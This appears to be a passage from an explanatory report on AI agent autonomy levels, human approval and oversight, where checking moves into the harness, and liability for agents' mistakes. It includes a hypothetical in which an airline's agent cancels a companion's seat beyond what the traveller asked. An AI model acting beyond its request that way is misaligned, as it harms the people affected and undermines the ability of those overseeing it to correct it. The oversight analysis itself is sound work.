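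| Permission level | What people do | The data-repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | carry out the work, calling the agent for single tasks | checks one data source when an engineer asks |
| A2, "instructions on" | decide and act on its advice | finds gaps and recommends repairs that engineers carry out |
| A3, "eyes on" | supervise its actions | starts repairs, with a person approving the consequential ones |
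| A4, "mind on" | set goals and limits in advance | finds and repairs gaps without step-by-step supervision |
| A5, "mind off" | set policy | decides which data to maintain and how, within company policy |

ExxonMobil runs the agent at A3, although it is capable of A4, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems use. Another of the company's agents, which advises engineers on oil wells, is capable of A3 but stays at A2 because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well.

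The separation is useful because a company can install a better model without automatically giving it more freedom. But the level number doesn't always show which decisions are left to people. At A3, an action may need a person's approval, or it may go ahead without approval if someone can reverse it or limit the damage. One A3 agent could therefore ask for approval before every repair, while another never asks.

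The same level number can also mean different things in different schemes. Safin and Balta use five levels of autonomy too, adapted from earlier work. At their fourth level, the agent pauses for approval before consequential actions, whereas at A4 in the ExxonMobil scheme, nobody approves individual actions. A buyer told only that an agent runs "at level four" can't tell whether it will ask for approval before making a payment.

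### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Zheng and colleagues would allow A5 with strong justification and safeguards. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) rejects full autonomy outright. According to Safin and Balta's summary, the paper argues that risks to people rise steadily with an agent's autonomy, and that semi-autonomous systems with meaningful human oversight offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

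The case for keeping people involved is strongest against the last step, from very little human involvement to none. An automatic limit covers only the dangers that someone foresaw, while a person may recognise one that nobody did, as the maintainer did in July when he refused the malicious change. Going from three human decisions a day to none saves a few minutes but removes the chance that a person will catch such a danger.

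Critics can reply that risk doesn't rise at every step. When Anthropic compared its classifier with paid testers, the classifier caught far more of the planted dangerous commands, so removing the person from that decision probably made the agent safer. Waiting for a person can also do harm, for instance if an agent detects an intruder in a company's network at night but can't lock them out until someone wakes up.

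This reply refutes the claim that more human involvement is always safer, but it doesn't show that an agent should have no human oversight. Auto mode's users still set the goal, and they can interrupt the run and review the result. The company in the night-time example could authorise the lockout in advance and have someone review it in the morning.

Others say that requiring approval for every action adds friction without adding safety. Their best evidence is that people stop reading frequent prompts. The arithmetic also supports them, since at 3,600 actions an hour a reviewer would have to approve one every second. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own.

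But the evidence on habitual approval comes from requests that were frequent and often hard to understand. It is weak evidence of how a person would handle two requests a day, each explaining in plain words what will happen and whether anyone can undo it. Claude Code's users, for example, turned down plans far more often than commands. Approval fatigue therefore gives a company little reason to drop well-designed approvals along with the bad ones.

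Opponents of full autonomy and critics of constant prompts disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both can accept that people shouldn't have to approve file edits one by one but should approve a large payment. They disagree about the decisions in between, and about whether an agent with a long clean record should ever run without any human check.

### Checking that moves somewhere else

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that when people stop watching an agent, the checking moves into the harness, which has to hold permissions, keep records, stop the agent at the right moment and help repair mistakes. If the harness does only some of this, whoever discovers the damage has to do the rest.

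Suppose a traveller asks an airline's AI agent to change a booking, and the agent also cancels a companion's seat. The log may record every step, so that the airline can reconstruct what happened. But the companion gets no notice and finds out at the airport, with no reference number for the agent's action and no obvious way to challenge it, and can't get the mistake corrected in time.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other public documents to find out how common such gaps are in published accounts of agents. They recorded which functions each document described clearly and which it described only in part.

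| Function | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or records of actions | 37 | 23 |
| A checkpoint placed before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

These figures don't show how many agents lack the controls. A company may have checkpoints it hasn't described, and a paper about how well agents use websites has little reason to discuss appeals. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and a single person did most of the coding. The high counts in the last column may be more informative, because they mean that many documents mentioned human review or rollback without saying clearly when the review happened or what the rollback covered.

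A stronger objection is that moving the work of checking can also reduce it. OpenAI's Auto-review and mathematicians' proof checkers both save people far more checking than they leave them to do. Shi and DiFranzo's argument is therefore stronger about responsibility than about labour. People must still choose the rules, respond when they fail and put things right, even if that takes a hundredth of the time.

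Under the AI Act, if a high-risk system contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the deployer must explain the system's role to the people affected. A rejected applicant could ask for this explanation, though it wouldn't reopen the decision. The airline passenger probably couldn't ask for one, because ordinary bookings aren't among the high-risk uses.

### Who measures, who pays and who controls the next agent

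None of these approaches specifies who should establish that an agent is reliable enough. Article 14 sets no error rate. The Singapore Consensus tells developers to use performance data when they relax approvals, which lets a company that sells an agent judge its own product. ExxonMobil's reviewers assign the levels, and Zheng and colleagues leave the question of how much such judgments vary to future work. Those who want to keep agents semi-autonomous also need to measure reliability, because a person can oversee an agent meaningfully only if she knows roughly how often it fails and in what way. An outside body could test reliability, as METR tests capability, but it would need realistic tasks and access to records that companies rarely share.

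Liability is a little clearer in Europe. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains that the directive requires companies to disclose evidence. It also lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either too difficult to prove. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

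That helps an injured person who can't reconstruct what an agent did, but it doesn't settle how a provider and a deployer should share the blame. If the recruiter approved an unlawful rejection after two seconds, the provider can point to her approval, and she can reply that her employer expected 400 more approvals before lunch. The permission levels don't resolve this either. At A5, Zheng and colleagues hold the delegating organisation accountable, which is sensible inside one company but doesn't bind a court. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that methods for attributing responsibility are still immature.

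Delegation between agents makes both problems harder. Safin and Balta treat it as a way to increase autonomy, since a specialised agent takes over part of the task that a person used to handle. According to Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines assess a system of several agents as a whole. Zheng and colleagues do the same when they rate capability. This works if one company runs all the agents. The Singapore Consensus says whoever operates the software coordinating the agents should keep oversight consistent along the chain.

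There may be no such operator when agents from different companies work together. The screening agent might send another firm's agent a request to verify a candidate's work history, and that agent might pass the request to one that searches court records. Each firm may have tested its own agent and kept a person in charge of it. If the last agent mixes up two people with the same name, the recruiter sees only a failed check. She can stop her own agent but not the other two.
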